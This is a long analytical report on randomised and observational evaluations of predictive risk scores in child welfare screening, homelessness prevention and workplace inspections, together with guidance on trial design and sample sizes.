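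Investigations can affect the hospital records. An investigator may send a child for a medical check, so the researchers ignored visits in the first 30 days. Parents under investigation might also avoid hospitals. The total number of visits was almost the same in both groups, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 40 fewer visits per 100 children to 35 more, so this comparison could easily miss enough avoidance to explain the fall in injuries.

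### How well the score predicted harm

The control group was close to a silent run. In this group, children with higher scores had more harm on the hospital index and were removed from their homes more often. Investigators, who did not use the score, also rated these children as higher risk. The researchers found similar patterns across racial, ethnic, sex and income groups.

AUT's *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020) reports a similar check on the related tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Children the tool identified as at risk were much more likely to go to hospital for injuries, abuse or self-harm.

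The Colorado score therefore contained information about harm that the developers had not trained it to predict. But the researchers report the results as averages for five score bands and give no precision, recall or AUC for the trial's own cases, so it is unclear whether the model matched its reported AUC of 0.76 on those cases.

### What happened to the children

The table gives hospital visits per 100 children, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

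| Type of visit | Control group | Effect of showing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −6.9 (−15.3 to 1.5) |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 (−7.1 to 0.3) |
| Avoidable emergency room visit | 13.7 | −1.6 (−4.9 to 1.7) |
| Exposure to drugs or other substances | 7.9 | −3.4 (−6.9 to 0.1) |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 (−1.2 to 0.2) |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −0.2 (−0.9 to 0.5) |

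Injury visits fell by 21%, but the interval runs from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2%. The harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.099 to 0.001 (p = 0.046). All six estimates point in the same direction, but they are not independent, because one emergency visit for an injury counts in at least two of them.

The overall investigation rate did not change. The estimated difference is 0.1 percentage points, with an interval of about 4 points either way.

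Much of the fall in harm comes from a small number of children. About 47 children made up the 1% with the highest harm index, and the published percentages imply that about 31 were in the control group and 16 in the score group. Their index values were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the average. If they averaged about 6 standard deviations above it, having about 15 fewer of them in the score group would account for the whole effect on the index.

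An alternative index, which counts only whether a child had each kind of visit at all, fell by 0.038 with a standard error of 0.032. So there is little evidence that showing the score reduced the number of children who were harmed. It may have prevented repeated harm to a few children, which would still be valuable, but a handful of unusual cases could produce the same result by chance.

The researchers' cost estimate depends on the same few children. They assume 20 fewer children are maltreated and that each case prevented saves the public $62,500, or $1.25 million in total. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, so preventing just five cases would cover its cost.

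### Why the injury figure fell from 32% to 21%

The estimated fall in injury hospitalisations was 32% in an abstract for the American Economic Association's 2024 session *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services*, 29% in the January 2025 version of Grimon and Mills's paper, and 21% in the February 2026 version. The January 2025 version also gives the fall as 6 percentage points, but this is really 0.06 fewer visits per child, because some children had several visits.

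The 29% came from the 3,431 children who entered the trial in its first year. The latest version uses all 4,681, which is better because the researchers had not planned to leave anyone out. They found no effect on harm among the last quarter of children to enter the trial, and suggest they had too little time to observe those children. But a short follow-up reduces the number of visits in both groups, so it should not by itself remove a percentage difference. With so few visits, chance could have hidden a real effect in the last quarter or exaggerated the effect among children who entered earlier.

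Another early result no longer holds. The 2024 abstract reported that workers who could see the score investigated more low-scoring children and fewer high-scoring ones. The researchers later found that this pattern came from 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody used the tool.

### Black children and other groups

Among children with below-median scores in the control group, teams investigated about 69% of Black children and 27% of the others. When the score was available, they investigated 32% and 30%. The paper's text gives the gap in the control group as 60 points, but its regression results give 43. Workers may have assumed that these Black children were at high risk, then reconsidered when they saw a low score.

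This result is fragile. The trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest of the four combinations of group and risk level had 23. Since siblings share a decision, a few families could have produced much of the change. The 95% interval for the fall in the gap runs from 5 to 75 points. The change was not statistically significant in the researchers' planned analysis, which used the full 1 to 20 scale. They found no increase in harm among low-scoring Black children, but there were too few of these children to rule one out.

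Gaps in later harm also appeared to narrow. The gap fell by 82% between Hispanic and other children, 80% between girls and boys, 62% between Black and other children, and 55% between children from families on food stamps and others. None of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four together, but this came from a software error that Grimon and Mills have since corrected.

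### How a score might help workers who do not follow it

Workers investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at nearly the same rate, with or without access to the score. These similar rates do not mean that workers chose at random, because the law requires some investigations and rules out others, and many high-scoring children already had an open case. In the previous year, the agency had investigated 30% of the children with the highest scores.

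The researchers think the score helped workers choose better among children with similar scores. To test this, they compared later harm in the two groups among children whom teams decided not to investigate. The two groups of families started out alike, so if these children came to less harm in the score group, its teams were probably better at recognising who was safe. The harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the score group, though the difference was only marginally significant.

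Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the score group, compared with 6% in the control group. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on hospital records and the investigators did not use the score.

The proposed explanation is that a quick summary of the family's past left workers more time to think about the present. Their notes became slightly more likely to mention siblings or custody (up 4.1 percentage points from 59%) and to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior" (up 4.3 points from 65%). These changes fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the researchers chose the word lists themselves, and recording a separate score for each child could add words such as "sibling" to the notes even if the discussion didn't change.

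The size of the effect is also hard to explain. The estimate implies about 88 fewer injury visits in the score group, whose teams investigated roughly 775 children. The number of investigations stayed the same, so the benefit would have to come mainly from investigating different children. If the score changed a quarter of the choices, each of those investigations would have had to prevent almost half an injury visit, but children in the control group averaged only 0.17 visits. Some of the children must have been at much higher risk than average, but the true effect is probably smaller than the estimate.

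### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the score made the decision, because the law would not allow it. Grimon and Mills instead used the control group to estimate what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores:

- If the workers and the score agreed about a child, the researchers used the harm that actually followed.
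- If only the workers chose to investigate, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This favours the score.
- If only the score would have led to an investigation, they subtracted a hypothetical benefit from the child's later harm and tried a range of values for it.

Workers with the score did better than this favourable estimate unless investigations were extremely effective, but the difference was not statistically significant. Following the score alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did, with no sign that this would have reduced harm to them any further.

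The researchers also asked whether the agency should automatically investigate every child with a score of 20. Among children with that score whom teams did not investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group but only 0.1 above in the score group (p = 0.07). Workers who saw the score may therefore have already found most of the children an automatic rule would catch.

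Boston restaurant inspectors who departed from their algorithm found fewer violations, but the Colorado workers may have done better than their score by departing from it. One likely reason is that the Colorado workers knew the allegation, which the model didn't have. A model that could also use the allegation might do much better alone, so the comparison is weak evidence about automation in general.

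### How much the design can support

The same workers handled both groups, which removes differences in skill between teams, but they knew which families had scores. They may have applied what they learned from the tool to control families, which would make the measured effect too small. Or they may have given scored families some of the time and investigations that control families would have received, which would make it too large. The researchers compared days with many scored families to days with few and found no sign of this, although the estimates were imprecise.

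The number of outcomes is a more serious concern. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans, lists dozens, including new referrals, removals, services and the time spent on each decision. Showing the score had no clear effect on new referrals or removals. The researchers had named injuries and emergency visits as outcomes from the start. They detailed the hospital analysis in September 2022, after the trial ended but before they received the hospital records, so they could not have picked the visit types to suit the results.

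However, they had not planned how to combine the visits into one index or to examine the top 1% of children. Other ways of combining the visit counts give p-values between 0.045 and 0.10, so the result does not depend on one formula, but it stays close to the usual threshold for significance.

Grimon and Mills presented preliminary results from *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making* halfway through the trial. Looking at the data early can bias a trial if it influences when the trial stops, but this is not a concern for the hospital results because the researchers did not yet have those records.

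The tool's developers ran the random assignment and supplied the scores, and Grimon and Mills call their support indispensable. The two economists did not build the tool, and the outcome data came from the state's hospital association, which limits the developers' influence over the findings.

But the developers' software mistakenly overwrote the original assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers had to exclude. A faulty correction then made large sibling groups without a listed mother more likely to get the score, so the researchers adjusted for the number of siblings. The correction also moved 80 children from the control group to the score group. If none of the 80 had had a harmful visit, the effect on the index would fall to 0.041 (p = 0.10). Nothing suggests that anyone manipulated the trial, but small errors could change whether the result is statistically significant.

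### A second trial, in Douglas County

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman tested a similar tool in Douglas County, also in Colorado. Their trial randomly assigned teams to see the score on particular days, instead of assigning families. This makes it easy to compare how teams decide with and without the score, but a family with several referrals could meet both a team that saw the score and one that didn't, which makes any later difference in children's health harder to detect.

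According to Grimon and Mills, the Douglas County trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. It was too small to detect effects on later outcomes, partly because of the pandemic. Teams with the score became slightly more likely to investigate high-risk children, report Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

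Eiermann's team also studied transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 referrals, only some of which had a visible score. A high score changed the decision in just two cases. Workers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and dismissed those in the middle of the scale. When a score surprised them, they usually explained it away, and one worker said of such a score that "it doesn't really actually change my mind".

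Their objections were often sensible, such as that the model could not take into account a recent divorce or an injury described in the new report. Similar reasoning supposedly improved decisions in the larger county, but in Douglas County the team mostly used it to defend a decision they had already made.

The timing of the score may explain the difference. Douglas County's teams looked at it after their initial discussion and assessment, whereas the larger county's teams looked at it before deliberating. A trial could test this simply by randomly varying when the score appears. The transcripts date from soon after the tool was introduced, so workers may have used it differently as they gained experience.

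### When supervisors act on the score

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a newer trial, which randomised access to a risk score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors used the score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Showing them the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

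This supports the broader claim that a score can help even when staff keep the final decision, but not the claim that it works by directing attention elsewhere. Referrals are also a less independent outcome than hospital visits, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom neighbours or teachers might have reported. Referrals could therefore fall even if the placement did not help the child.

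Serious injuries are so rare that a convincing answer will probably need much more data. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) use about 130,000 records from another large US county, where teams could see the score in morning sessions but, because of a technical constraint, not in afternoon ones. Linking that many records to hospital visits could give a far more precise estimate. Without random assignment, though, the researchers would have to show that other differences between morning and afternoon cases did not explain the result.

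## Allegheny County's child welfare hotline: what staff said and noticed

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has given its child welfare hotline staff a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. Researchers at Auckland University of Technology led the work on the tool, as they did on the model in the larger Colorado trial. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the county decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons. The evidence comes instead from before-and-after comparisons, surveys and interviews with staff, and a software fault that gave staff some wrong scores. These sources are good evidence of how a tool can fail in daily use, but much weaker evidence of whether children are safer.

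When someone calls the hotline, a screener takes the report, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then decides. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, so staff have a choice mainly in cases of possible neglect, truancy or drug use by parents. These cases made up about three-quarters of the 15,768 referrals in 2017.

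The first version of the tool, which the county used until November 2018, predicted each child's risk of being removed from home within two years if the county investigated, and the risk of being reported again within two years if it did not. Staff saw only the highest result for any child in the referral, on a scale from 1 to 20. If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool showed a "mandatory" flag, which a supervisor could override. Investigators never saw the score.

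### Before and after the launch

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children referred in the 19 months before the tool's launch with about 34,000 referred from December 2016 to May 2018. They counted an investigation as accurate if the county took further action, such as opening a case, or if someone reported the child again within 60 days.

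| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate investigations, all children | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| White children | 39.3% | 46.4% |
| Black children | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| Children not investigated who had no new report within 60 days | 85.0% | 84.3% |

The improvement in investigations is statistically significant, but it is hard to attribute to the score. The share of accurate investigations had been about 54% in August 2013, three years before the tool, so it can change a lot for reasons other than the tool. It jumped by about 10 percentage points when the tool was fully in place, then fell by about half a point a month. The county had also changed its rules on preliminary home visits and given screeners a larger part in recommending decisions. The measure also favours the tool because it counts new reports, one of the two outcomes the model predicted.

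More white children had cases opened, so the county concluded that the tool had reduced racial disparities. This narrowed the gap between Black and white children but did not make investigations noticeably more accurate for Black children. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also point out that nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in each group, so a smaller gap in the county's decisions is not necessarily fairer.

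### When the scores were wrong

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that live database queries had been returning zeros for information that was in families' records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to study whether staff followed wrong scores. The researchers recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals on which staff had a choice, and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Most of the new scores matched the old ones or were close to them.

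Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. If staff had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated the same share of referrals at any given displayed score, whether or not it was correct. The extra investigations seem to have been justified. More than half of the investigations where the score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

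The results for the mandatory flag are less certain. Staff overrode 34% of all flags they saw and 43% of the flags that appeared by mistake. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a reanalysis, reports only 41 wrongly flagged referrals. The 95% interval for the 43% would therefore run from about 28% to 58%, so staff may have been no better at rejecting wrong flags than right ones. Wrong flags may even have prompted some unneeded investigations, since staff investigated wrongly flagged referrals more often than similar ones without a flag, and those investigations led to action less often.

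It is also unclear whether staff noticed that the low scores were wrong. A false zero can occur only when the record contains something to miss, and staff could still read that record themselves. A screener who ignored the score would therefore have investigated the same families. The study shows that staff had good information of their own, but not that they could spot a faulty score.

After the launch, staff investigated 71% of the referrals that should have had a flag, up from 58% before. They investigated these referrals about equally often whether or not the fault had lowered the displayed score, so the flag cannot explain the whole rise. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that most of the wrong scores were still fairly high, and that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

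### Why tests on archived data missed the fault

Before the launch, researchers ran the same historical records through the county's system and their own to check that both produced the same scores. This check could not reveal the fault because those records were already complete.

During a live call, some information was still in temporary tables, but parts of the software looked for it in the final tables, which it reached only later. A silent run could have exposed the problem, but only if the county had saved the inputs to each live score and recalculated those inputs once the records were complete. Checking accuracy alone might not have revealed it, because most scores were nearly right.

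Other inputs changed over time. New definitions of mental health diagnoses made some features much more or less common than in the training data, and incoming public benefits data no longer matched the older records. The county dropped the benefits data and most of the mental health data from the model's second version, and began building automatic alerts for unusual changes.

In a February 2017 survey, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. But they saw only the score, not the inputs behind it, so they could not tell whether the data were faulty or they disagreed with the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the inputs might have helped staff find the fault. It might also have discouraged them from checking the original records, which is how they avoided many mistakes.

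### What staff thought the score missed

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) studied how screeners and supervisors used the tool. How much staff relied on it depended on what they knew about the family that was missing from the model's data, how they thought its abilities compared with their own, and pressure from the organisation. Staff also knew that the model predicted something different from what they had to decide. Screeners decide whether a child needs an investigation now, whereas the model predicts removal over the next two years.

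In the county's survey, half the screeners were confident that the tool could assess risk. Doubters said it could not detect when a family was improving, for example because services were helping. Eiermann and colleagues heard a similar complaint in Colorado, that the tool there gave too much weight to the past, but they found no opposition to algorithms on principle.

The county thinks staff focus too much on the current allegation. Many of the flagged children whom staff did not investigate were older, with long histories and a new report that did not sound like abuse. Hospital data support the county's view that such children are at risk. Children with the highest removal score were about 21 times as likely as those with the lowest to go to hospital for a self-inflicted injury. But staff could agree that these children are at risk and still doubt that an investigation would help. The county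 has considered directing these teenagers to other kinds of support.

### Did staff discretion reduce racial disparities?

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that staff made the outcome less unequal than the algorithm alone would have. A GroupLens blog post about the research, published under the same title in 2022, gives the example of a worker who disregarded a ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant to the current report. Black families are more likely to have such records, so ignoring old ones could narrow the gap.

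Fogliato and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and their figures show what it rests on.

| Share of referrals investigated | With a Black child | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Highest scores only (hypothetical) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Staff reduced the disparity only in comparison with a policy that the county never used. The actual disparity was the same before and after the launch.

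A smaller gap also does not show that staff corrected a bias in the score. If they had followed the score for 60% of referrals and chosen the rest at random, the gap would also have fallen from 15 points to 9. When Fogliato and colleagues compared referrals with the same score and type of allegation, the odds of an investigation were about 50% higher if a Black child was involved. Details of the call that are missing from the data might justify some of this difference, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff were correcting for race. The evidence supports the narrower claim that investigating strictly by score would have widened the gap.

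### What the county changed

Staff told the county that calls with a high score for the predicted risk of a new report often did not seem to need an investigation. The county compared both of the tool's scores with hospital records and found that this score was less closely related to serious abuse and neglect than the other. It dropped the prediction of new reports from the tool's second version, introduced in November 2018. A later county report, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), gives the same reason, that a high score could reflect something other than serious harm. This was a good use of staff feedback because the county tested the complaint against data from outside the agency.

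Staff also asked the county to add the current allegation to the model. The county had first left it out so that staff could weigh it separately, but agreed to add it because this increased staff's confidence in the score. Greater confidence may lead staff to use a tool more, but it is not evidence that the tool has become more accurate.

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compared the second version of the tool with the period before any tool. Staff investigated more of the highest-risk children, but the share of investigations that led to services fell by 8 percentage points. Removals within 180 days of a referral that staff chose to investigate fell by 2.7 points. Removals also fell by 1.5 points after referrals that the law required the county to investigate, where the score played no part, so more than half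 of the drop may have had other causes. The period included the first year of the pandemic, which makes any effect of the tool harder to isolate.

### Collecting better evidence from staff

The county requires supervisors to give a written reason for overriding a high-risk flag. An agency can learn more from these reasons if it sorts them into a few groups, such as new information, a suspected data fault or a lack of suitable help, and compares what happened to the children in each group. But these reasons don't cover wrong scores that staff accepted, so the agency should also review a random sample of decisions that agreed with the score.

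The county also added a way for staff to report surprising scores. A screener and a data analyst could review these together, comparing the saved inputs with the original records. The screener knows what the caller said, and the analyst can tell whether a zero means "none" or "not found". They should also review some scores that staff did not report, because when a score was too low, staff could investigate the family anyway and had little reason to report it.

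The consultants Hornby Zeller Associates interviewed 23 administrators and staff in July 2016, before the tool's launch, and held another round of interviews that December. Starting before the launch made the interviews more useful because they recorded how people made decisions without the tool, which they might later have misremembered. In Wales, doctors' early hopes for their tool were a poor guide to how they later used it.

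Observing a workplace can reveal problems that nobody thinks to mention. In late 2017, when the hotline was short of staff and overwhelmed by calls, screeners began sorting referrals into piles by how serious they sounded before running the score. Some referrals in the least serious pile turned out a week or two later to have high scores. Managers had not reported the problem, and the county admits it was lucky to find out. It now tracks the time between each referral, score and decision. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that researchers need to observe such workplaces directly, because laboratory experiments leave out the time pressure and limited resources that shape decisions.

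The county's two staff surveys appear to have been small, so their results need careful interpretation. The percentages fit 16 and 18 respondents. The share who thought the tool would make practice worse rose from 6% to 11%, which probably means from one person to two. People who volunteer for interviews may also like or dislike a tool more than their colleagues do. An agency can check this by comparing how often volunteers and other staff override the score.

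Even experienced staff may have little chance to learn whether their overrides were right. If a screener closes a referral and the child is later hurt, the screener may hear about it only if someone calls the hotline again, and even then a colleague may take the call. The county could send screeners regular summaries of what happened to the children in their closed referrals, including hospital visits where the law allows. Without this feedback, a screener who is often wrong about low-risk families could remain as confident as one who is usually right.

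## How to allocate cases and how many a trial needs

Allegheny County did not run a randomised trial of its hotline score, so it could not establish whether the score made children safer. Random allocation can answer that kind of question if the agency randomises the right thing. The table compares six designs.

| Design | What the agency does | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
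| Silent run | Scores live cases and shows nobody the scores | Accuracy and fairness on live data | Whether staff would use the scores or anyone would benefit |
| Random withholding among flagged cases | Acts on some flagged cases, drawn by lot, and not on others | The effect of acting on a flag | How many cases the model misses |
| Random inspections across all scores | Inspects some cases at every level of risk | Precision, recall, base rate and group differences | Whether inspections do any good, unless it also follows uninspected cases |
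| Competing lists | Mixes the model's choices with those of staff | Which method finds more | What both methods miss |
| Random access to the score | Shows staff the score for a random share of cases | The effect of the score on decisions and outcomes | Whether the service itself works |
| Staggered introduction | Gives offices the tool in random order | The effect of the tool and everything that comes with it | Which part of the package mattered |

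How to allocate cases depends largely on how the agency learns the outcome. A silent run can measure accuracy for everyone if the records show every outcome, as they do for jail bookings. If only an inspection reveals the outcome, the agency has to choose some inspections at random to avoid the selective labels problem.

### A worked example with random inspections

Suppose a city's housing inspectorate oversees 10,000 rented homes and can inspect 200 a month. A model scores each home for the risk of a serious hazard. In normal use, inspectors would visit the 200 homes with the highest scores. For the trial, the inspectorate divides the homes into three bands and draws lots within each.

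| Score band | Homes | Inspected | Chance of inspection | Weight | Hazards found | Estimated hazards in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (200 highest scores) | 200 | 100 | 1 in 2 | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Next 1,800 | 1,800 | 60 | 1 in 30 | 30 | 12 | 360 |
| Remaining 8,000 | 8,000 | 40 | 1 in 200 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | | | 64 | 860 |

Each inspected home stands for itself and for similar homes that nobody visited. Its weight is one divided by its chance of inspection, so the method is called inverse-probability weighting:

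estimated hazards = sum over inspected homes of (1 if hazardous, 0 if not) / chance of inspection

Precision is 100 of 200, or 50%. Recall is 100 of 860, or 12%, and the base rate is 8.6%. Without the weights, recall would seem to be 50 of 64, or 78%, because inspectors spent half their visits on flagged homes. Even a perfect list of 200 homes could include only 23% of the hazards, so a recall of 12% is half the maximum possible.

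The same weights work for groups. Here the city has 5,000 homes in the east and 5,000 in the west.

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged homes inspected | 65 | 35 |
| Hazards found in the three bands | 35, 6 and 1 | 15, 6 and 1 |
| Estimated hazards | 450 | 410 |
| Precision | 54% | 43% |
| Recall | 16% | 7% |
| False positive share | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The model seems to find hazards in the east at twice the rate it finds them in the west, but one month of inspections is far too little to establish this. A single hazard in the lowest band counts as 200. Two hazards in 40 visits are consistent with anything from about 110 to 1,320 hazards in that band, which puts overall recall anywhere between 6% and 18%. If the rates stayed the same for a year, the range would narrow to between 10% and 14%. (Both ranges ignore the smaller uncertainty in the other bands.)

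Random inspections reduce the number of hazards found. Visiting all 200 flagged homes would have found about 100 hazards, 36 more than the trial found. The inspectorate could learn more from the 100 visits to unflagged homes by making about 70 of them in the lowest band, where most of the uncertainty lies.

The method also requires every home to have some chance of inspection, and the inspectorate must record that chance when it selects homes at random. Inspectors then have to complete the visits. If they give up on homes where nobody answers the door, and those homes are in worse repair, weighting will not correct the error. Senegal's tax inspectors left so many audits unstarted that weighting would not have corrected the comparison.

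### Allegheny County: a silent run for rental assistance

No weights are needed when the records cover everyone. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes the Allegheny County model mentioned earlier. In its silent run, 22 of the 100 people on the list later used homelessness services (95% interval about 15% to 31%).

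The model scores tenants facing eviction, about 2% of whom use homelessness services within a year. On past records, its precision averaged 20% and ranged from 14% to 25%. A simple ranking by how recently someone had been homeless averaged 15%, and the live result is just compatible with that figure too. With little work, the county could settle whether the model beats the simple ranking by drawing up both lists for the same date and checking them against the same records.

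Of the 12 listed people who received rental assistance anyway, four still used homelessness services. If the assistance kept the other eight housed, 30 of the 100 would have become homeless without it. The list's precision without assistance would therefore have been between 22% and 30%, assuming the assistance did no harm.

The more useful finding for the county is that 17 of the 22 had not asked for or received help. The ordinary process could not have reached them because it waits for tenants to call.

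A silent run also rules out leakage, because data from after the prediction date does not exist yet when the model makes its predictions. Vajiac and colleagues had found leakage during development. Whether the county had had to estimate a tenant's age was a strong predictor of homelessness, because the county's system filled in ages when people used a service, including services they used after the prediction date.

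One run of 100 people is too small to check differences between groups. On past records, the model identified 55% of people returning to homelessness but only 4% of those becoming homeless for the first time, who make up about half the total. The records also don't cover everyone, since someone sleeping in a car may never use a shelter.

The researchers planned to run a randomised trial next. They would draw up one list using the model and another using the current process, then give financial assistance to a random part of each. Comparing the unassisted groups from the two lists would show which list contained people at higher risk. Comparing assisted and unassisted people on the same list would show whether the assistance helped.

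The trial would deny payment to some applicants who would otherwise have received it, so as an alternative the researchers suggested comparing people who happened to call when funds were available with people who called when the money had run out. An earlier study in Chicago did this and found that callers on funded days were 76% less likely to become homeless within six months.

### Los Angeles County: a promising pilot and a trial still running

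The Homelessness Prevention Unit in Los Angeles County contacts people a model rates as high-risk and offers them a case manager and, on average, about $6,500 in financial help. In the data used to build the model, 24% of those rated high-risk became homeless, compared with 7% of everyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Preventing homelessness a statistical art to predict and measure the unknown* (2025).

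Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues (2025), in *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit*, followed 1,620 people from the pilot for 18 months. Staff enrolled 335 of them. Of those enrolled, 1.8% later used street outreach or interim housing, which is 71% lower than the adjusted rate of 6.2% among the others.

That percentage represents only about 6 of the 335 users, whereas the adjusted rate would imply about 21. The main outcome for both the model and the later trial is broader and includes any official record of homelessness. On that measure, the rates were 26.6% and 30.9%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

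The comparison is also between people who enrolled and people who did not. Someone in the middle of an eviction may be harder to reach by phone and more likely to become homeless. Those who enrolled had fewer arrests and mental health crises before the programme, and adjusting for recorded history cannot remove unrecorded differences.

Blackwell and colleagues took another approach, using the fact that the unit had assigned people to case managers at random within household type and language. People did better when their manager enrolled more of their clients in the programme. This is better evidence that the programme helps, but managers who are good at enrolling people may also be good at the rest of the job, which could explain part of the result.

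The randomised trial began in February 2023. Staff contact a random selection of people from the high-risk list, and the control group gets no outreach. The California Policy Lab's *Evaluation of LA County Homelessness Prevention Unit* gives 2027 as the expected date for results. The lab is evaluating a programme that depends on a model it built, but random assignment and official records limit how much that could affect the findings.

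### Testing a new rule on old inspections

An agency that has inspected sites at random can test a new targeting rule without running another trial. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) did this for the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces.

Each year OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates. Many local offices could not visit every workplace listed, so they specified how many they could visit, and software picked that many at random. OSHA had set up this lottery only to share out the work, but from 2001 to 2010 it created a trial with more than 16,000 entries.

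To test a rule that sends inspectors where the model predicts the most injuries, the researchers proceeded roughly as follows:

1. Split the workplaces in the lottery into two random halves.
2. In one half, use the workplaces that the lottery passed over to train a model of injuries without an inspection.
3. Score the other half and mark the workplaces that the new rule would have selected.
4. Among the marked workplaces, compare later injuries at those the lottery chose with injuries at those it passed over.

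The lottery did not depend on the new rule, so step 4 compares similar workplaces. The researchers repeated the process with 250 different splits and took the median result. They also tested a rule that ranks workplaces by the estimated benefit of an inspection.

They found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces with the largest expected benefit from inspection, and nearly as many by inspecting those with the most expected injuries. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, by the same researchers, estimates that better targeting could have prevented up to 16,000 more injuries over the decade. Ranking by risk worked far better here than for the student-aid reminders, perhaps because workplaces with many injuries have more to prevent.

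As a stricter check, Johnson and colleagues trained the models on the 2001–2006 lists and applied them to 2007–2010. Their appendix labels the columns of these results inconsistently, but the conclusion is the same under either reading. Depending on the reading, assigning an inspection prevented 0.8 or 1.0 serious injuries a year at workplaces selected by predicted injuries, and 0.6 or 0.7 at those selected by estimated benefit. The average across all workplaces in the lottery was about 0.2. With standard errors of around 0.3, the results don't show which of the two selection rules prevents more injuries.

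Old inspections cannot test a rule that would send inspectors to apparently safe workplaces, because all of the workplaces in these data had high past injury rates. A new rule might also change how uninspected employers behave. To check this, the researchers compared workplaces just above and just below OSHA's cut-offs, where the chance of inspection jumped by about 31 percentage points. Among uninspected workplaces, injuries did not differ between the two groups.

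That check is weaker than it looks. At the main cut-off, the interval includes changes in injuries of up to about 12% in either direction, which is larger than the estimated effect of an inspection. OSHA also did not tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so they had little reason to react, but they might react to an announced rule.

### The sample-size formula

Statistical power is the chance that a trial of a given size detects an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and call a result significant at p < 0.05. To compare shares p₁ and p₂ in two groups of equal size, they need:

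n per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the further 0.84 ensures that four trials in five get there. A trial can therefore reliably detect an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Here is what the formula gives for some of the questions in the earlier cases:

| Question | Shares compared | Cases needed per group |
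|---|---|---|
| Does outreach reduce jail bookings by Johnson County's estimate? | 51% and 47.3% | 2,900 |
| Is one group's false discovery rate higher, as in Amsterdam? | 39.6% and 33.3% | 900 flagged cases |
| Is the Allegheny model better than the simple ranking? | 20% and 15% | 900 |
| Does rental assistance halve homelessness on the model's list? | 22% and 11% | 175 |
| Does it halve homelessness on a first-come, first-served list? | 3% and 1.5% | 1,500 |

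Rodolfa and colleagues report a standard error of 4.5 points for bookings in the Johnson County trial, so the trial could reliably detect only a change of about 13 points or more. If outreach really lowers bookings by 3.7 points, the trial had about a 13% chance of finding a significant effect. Any significant estimate would have had to be at least 8.8 points, more than twice the true effect. This is why small trials that find significant effects tend to exaggerate them.

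The trial added about 31 people a month to the top-tier outreach group. At that pace, reaching 2,900 would take nearly eight years. A county in this position could join with other counties, or choose an outcome that the programme affects more directly, such as mental health care in this trial.

Fairness tests also need many cases. Amsterdam's live pilot flagged only 408 applications across all groups, too few to detect a gap in false discovery rates like the one in the table. Unequal groups increase the number needed. If one group receives a tenth of the flags, the city needs roughly 500 flagged cases from that group and 4,600 from the other, almost three times the total for equal groups.

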